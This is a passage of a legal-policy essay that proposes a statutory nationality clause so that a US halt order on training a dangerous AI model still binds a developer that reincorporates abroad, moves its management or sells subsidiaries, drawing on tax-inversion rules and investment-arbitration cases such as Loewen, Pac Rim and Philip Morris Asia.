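Another possible explanation for the decline in inversions is that Congress cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% in December 2017. American Action Forum's *Recalling Inversions* (2021) credits the cut for the absence of any major inversion since, and CFO Brew's *In 2013 the Treasury took a bold step to crack down on* (2025) also gives it more credit than the Treasury's rules. The cut came too late to explain the fall in 2016, but the expectation of it may explain part of the fall in 2017, when Pfizer's chief executive said that large deals were waiting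 for tax reform. Most likely the rules stopped many inversions and the tax cut then removed much of the reason to attempt them.

A government enforcing a halt order can remove the developer's reason for leaving only by letting the training go ahead. The three foreign takeovers also suggest that a developer that can't escape by changing its charter may sell itself to a foreign buyer. The home state would then lose the developer's American owners and perhaps its American managers.

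Several bills in Congress would broaden the tax rule by treating the combined company as American if the old shareholders kept more than 50% of it, or if it were managed and controlled primarily in the United States. All three versions of the Irish parent would then count as American. Senator Dick Durbin and nine colleagues introduced the latest bill against inversions, the U.S. Congress' *Stop Corporate Inversions Act of 2026* (2026), on 11 February.

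### Continuous nationality and the Loewen case

Article 10 of the International Law Commission's draft articles limits international claims by the dates of a company's nationality instead of its ownership. The company must remain a national of the claiming state from the injury until the formal claim, and continuity is presumed if it was a national on both dates. This requirement has an exception for a company that ceased to exist because of the injury. The state can no longer pursue the claim if the company later acquires the nationality of the state the claim is against. The rule prevents a company from changing nationality after an injury to have a more powerful government pursue its claim.

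*Loewen v. United States* shows how strict the rule can be. The Loewen Group was a Canadian company that owned funeral homes across North America. In 1995 a Mississippi jury ordered it to pay $500 million to a local competitor. To delay payment while it appealed, Loewen would normally have had to post a $625 million bond. It settled for $175 million instead. In 1998 it brought a claim against the United States under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which let Canadian investors seek compensation for unfair treatment.

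Loewen then went bankrupt, and its business emerged in January 2002 as an American company, Alderwoods. Just before that, Loewen transferred the NAFTA claim to a new Canadian company, Nafcanco, which Alderwoods owned. In June 2003 the arbitrators called the Mississippi trial a disgrace but dismissed the claim, holding that the claimant had to remain Canadian until the case was resolved. Nafcanco was formally Canadian, but its only business was the claim, and an American company would have received any money it won. The arbitrators also held that Loewen had not shown that it had tried every reasonable remedy in the American courts.

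Loewen would have met the first part of Article 10, since it was Canadian when it filed the claim. Its later change to American nationality is the kind that the second part covers. The Commission finished its articles three years after the award, and its general rule uses the shorter period, which ends when the state presents the claim.

Loewen did not become American to gain an advantage, but it lost its claim because of the change. A rule based on fixed dates can therefore work without an inquiry into motive, which makes it quick to apply but sometimes harsh.

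### Restructuring before a foreseeable dispute

Arbitrators examine motive when a company changes nationality before it brings a claim. They accept that an investor may choose a nationality for its treaty protection, much as it may choose one for tax reasons. They refuse to hear the claim if the investor made the choice when it could already foresee the dispute. Two awards differ slightly on where that limit falls.

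Pac Rim Cayman was a subsidiary of a Canadian mining company that wanted to mine gold in El Salvador. In December 2007 it moved its registration from the Cayman Islands to Nevada, the reverse of the example developer's first move. This made it a US company, so it could use a trade agreement between the United States and Central American countries. Canada was not a party to that agreement. In March 2008 El Salvador's president publicly opposed new mining permits, and in 2009 Pac Rim brought a claim.

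In *Pac Rim Cayman v. El Salvador* (2012), El Salvador argued that the company's change of nationality was an abuse. The arbitrators held that such a change normally becomes abusive once the company can see an actual dispute, or can foresee a specific one as a "very high probability". They found that Pac Rim had moved before that point. It still lost its claim under the trade agreement, because El Salvador could deny the agreement's benefits to a Canadian-owned company with no substantial business in the United States. Pac Rim continued its case under El Salvador's own investment law and lost in 2016.

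In *Philip Morris Asia v. Australia* (2015), the tribunal found that the company's claim was an abuse of rights. On 29 April 2010 Australia announced that it would require plain packaging for cigarettes. In February 2011 Philip Morris Asia, a Hong Kong company, acquired the group's Australian business from a Swiss company in the same group. Australia had an investment treaty with Hong Kong but not with Switzerland. Philip Morris Asia gave notice of a claim four months later, before parliament had passed the law.

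Philip Morris argued that political changes in Australia had left the law uncertain and that it had other business reasons for the reorganisation. The arbitrators rejected both arguments. They held that a dispute is foreseeable when there is a "reasonable prospect" that a measure which could lead to a claim will materialise. They also found that gaining treaty protection was the main, and perhaps the only, reason for the reorganisation.

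The outcome of these cases depends on when the company changed nationality, what dispute it could foresee at the time, and why it made the change. Suppose the example developer had warning of the halt order. On 10 January, outside evaluators reported to the government that the model was dangerous, and the developer received a copy of the report. On 5 February, officials warned the developer that they might seek an order, and on 20 February they applied for one. The table assumes that the developer converted into a Cayman company mainly to escape such an order.

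| Date of the conversion | "Very high probability" (Pac Rim) | "Reasonable prospect" (Philip Morris) |
|---|---|---|
| December | Not abusive | Not abusive |
| 15 January | Probably not abusive | Arguable |
| 10 February | Arguable | Abusive |
| 25 February | Abusive | Abusive |

The Philip Morris standard is better for halt orders because a developer knows more about its model than the government does and can probably foresee an order before officials have decided to seek it.

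### Denying a benefit and imposing a duty

All of these cases deny a company a benefit without imposing a duty on it. Philip Morris Asia lost its claim, but it remained a Hong Kong company and could keep the Australian business. The arbitrators only had to decline to hear the case, and nobody needed to enforce that decision against Philip Morris.

A halt order imposes a duty to stop work and threatens punishment for disobedience. The best source of United States authority over a Cayman company in Singapore is the developer's American nationality on 1 March, since an investment award against abusive restructuring does not confer that authority. The United States could validly bind the developer on that day, and the argument is that the duty continues even if the developer loses that nationality. Similarly, people who give up their citizenship still owe the fines they had already incurred.

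The investment cases support this argument indirectly, by showing that tribunals don't consider it arbitrary to disregard a nationality that a company acquired for the sake of a dispute it could foresee. The International Court's comments in *Barcelona Traction* on lifting the corporate veil to prevent evasion also support the argument. But a foreign court could accept all of this and still refuse to help enforce an American order.

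### The EU's check before a company leaves

European Union law requires a check for abuse before a company changes nationality from one member state to another. Under Directive 2019/2121, a limited liability company that converts from the law of one member state to that of another needs a certificate from a court, notary or other authority in the state it is leaving. Member states had to put the directive into national law by 31 January 2023.

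The authority must refuse the certificate if it finds that the conversion has a criminal purpose, or an abusive or fraudulent purpose that leads to or aims at evading EU or national law. It normally has three months to decide. If it has serious doubts, it can take up to three more, and it can consult an independent expert. The directive's introductory recitals list facts to weigh together, including the company's employees, assets, tax residence and place of business.

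Checking beforehand is important because the conversion cannot be declared void once it has properly taken effect. The state of departure can still impose penalties under its criminal, tax and other laws. Delaware's procedure has no comparable advance check.

The recitals treat it as a sign of good faith if the company will have its real management or business in the new state. American tax law has its 25% exception for similar reasons, and Pac Rim might have kept its treaty claim if it had done substantial business in Nevada. These rules were designed to catch companies that move only on paper, but real moves are the greater danger to a halt order. A Cayman conversion that leaves everyone in San Francisco does little harm, while a developer that moves its researchers, servers and weights to Singapore can finish the forbidden run. A halt-order statute should therefore have no exception for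 companies that really relocate.

### A nationality clause for a halt order

A clause for an American halt-order statute could combine the useful parts of these rules:

1. The reference date is the day the government serves the halt order or, if earlier, the day it notifies the developer that it has applied for one. Renewals keep the same date.
2. The order binds a developer that met any of three tests on the reference date. It existed under American law, its senior officers directed it from the United States, or US persons held more than half of its votes and it trained the model at least partly in the United States. Later changes to its charter, management or ownership do not release it.
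3. If the developer changed its charter, management or ownership in the 12 months before the reference date, a court may disregard the change. The government must show that the developer could reasonably foresee a halt order and that escaping one was a main purpose of the change.
4. The order binds the developer's legal successors. It also binds anyone who acquires the model, or control of the project, after the reference date and knows about the order. The developer must use its control over other companies to stop them from doing what the order forbids.
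5. While the order lasts, the developer needs approval to reincorporate, add a new parent, move its senior management abroad, send the weights abroad or give up control of a company that has a copy. Officials must decide within 30 days, and may refuse only if the move would make the order substantially harder to enforce.

The first two parts work like the continuity rule in *Loewen*. After the reference date, the developer's motive does not matter, so a court can decide quickly. The third part covers the period before that date, when the developer may still have had honest reasons to move, so the court asks the three questions from the investment cases.

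Under the second part, as under the TikTok statute, meeting any one of the three tests of corporate nationality is enough, but the ownership threshold is much higher. The fourth part builds on the rules about successors and on the duties that sanctions and investment laws impose on parent companies. The fifth part narrows the EU's check to developers already under an order.

### The three moves under the clause

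The example developer received no warning, so its reference date is 1 March. The table follows the moves described earlier.

| Move | Effect of the clause | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Converts into a Cayman company on 24 March | The order still binds it, and converting without approval is a separate offence | Delaware may register the move unless federal law forbids it |
| Moves its senior management to Singapore by 15 April | The order still binds it, and the company needed approval | The executives are free to emigrate as individuals |
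| Has its London subsidiary start the run in April, using a copy of the model from January | The developer must use its votes to stop the run | The clause does not bind the subsidiary itself, and Britain may object to the instruction |
| Sells 60% of the London subsidiary in June | The developer needed approval, and the order binds a buyer who knew about it | A foreign buyer may own nothing in the United States |

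The clause matters most for a developer that combines the first two moves. Without it, the developer would be foreign under both the incorporation test and the real-seat test by mid-April, and a renewed order might not cover it. The clause makes coverage depend on the developer's nationality on 1 March instead.

The London subsidiary is the hardest case because it received its copy of the model before the reference date, and so did not acquire it in defiance of any order. Congress could still bind the subsidiary, as it binds other foreign subsidiaries under the Cuba sanctions, but that would revive the argument in *Sensor* about whether a parent's nationality passes to its subsidiary. The clause avoids most of that argument by placing the duty on the developer and controlling the sale.

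There is also a gap for people who leave without the model. If 30 researchers resign, move to Singapore and start again with new investors and code, their company is probably not a successor. The government could try to show that they had taken over the project, but an order that bound every researcher in every later job would be very hard to justify.

### Objections and replies

The ownership test could cover a company formed and managed in Canada, but only if it also trained the model at least partly in the United States. That territorial link matters, since the Third Restatement advised against regulating foreign companies merely because Americans own them. Under the clause, the United States claims no authority over a Delaware corporation that it lacked on 1 March. A more serious objection is that a developer could remain bound for decades after losing every link to the country. Even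 the extra tax rules for inverted companies last only ten years. Each renewal should therefore require fresh evidence that the model is dangerous.

The host state may also claim the developer as its own. If the developer has moved to Singapore and hired 500 people there, Singapore's government may see an American order as interference in a Singaporean business and could order the developer to continue, as France did with Dresser's subsidiary. The fixed date gives the two governments a way to decide whose order takes priority, because it lets the state that regulated the developer first finish the process it began, but Singapore does not have to accept that. The statute should therefore excuse a developer that the host state compels to continue, unless the developer asked to be compelled. It would also help if the order covered only the particular model and not the developer's other work in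 Singapore.

The objection about fair notice is partly right. A company should know whether an order binds it before a court punishes it, and it is not always clear whether a company is "directed from the United States". The government can reduce the problem by naming the developer in the order, stating which test it relies on, and letting the developer ask a court for a quick ruling. Because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal punishment, the 12-month look-back should decide only who has to obey from now on. A conversion that was lawful in January should not become an offence in March, even though Congress applied its 2004 tax rule to earlier deals.

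The approval rule would also burden developers that move for honest reasons. A developer might want to move to Europe to be nearer its customers, as Langdock did, and the need for approval could delay a merger or frighten investors. The burden is limited because the rule covers only developers already under an order and officials must decide within 30 days. Officials could also approve an honest move on conditions, such as leaving the weights in Oregon and accepting the authority of American courts. But the clause gives developers a reason to leave before any order is foreseeable, which would be legitimate under the reasoning in *Pac Rim*, so a country that wants to keep its developers can't rely on the clause alone.

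The most damaging objection is that the government still cannot enforce its order abroad. Section 7874 works largely because inverted companies keep American income that the government can tax. A developer with no American property, customers or staff can ignore an order that legally binds it. But the clause gives the government a chance to act before the developer reaches that position. Officials could require a deposit before approving a move, and the developer would forfeit it if it resumed the run. The deposit would have to reflect the model's value, because a developer that expects to earn $5 billion from the model would readily accept losing $500 million. A developer that leaves without seeking approval forfeits no deposit, but its executives risk arrest if they return, and American chip suppliers and cloud companies have a clear reason to stop serving it.
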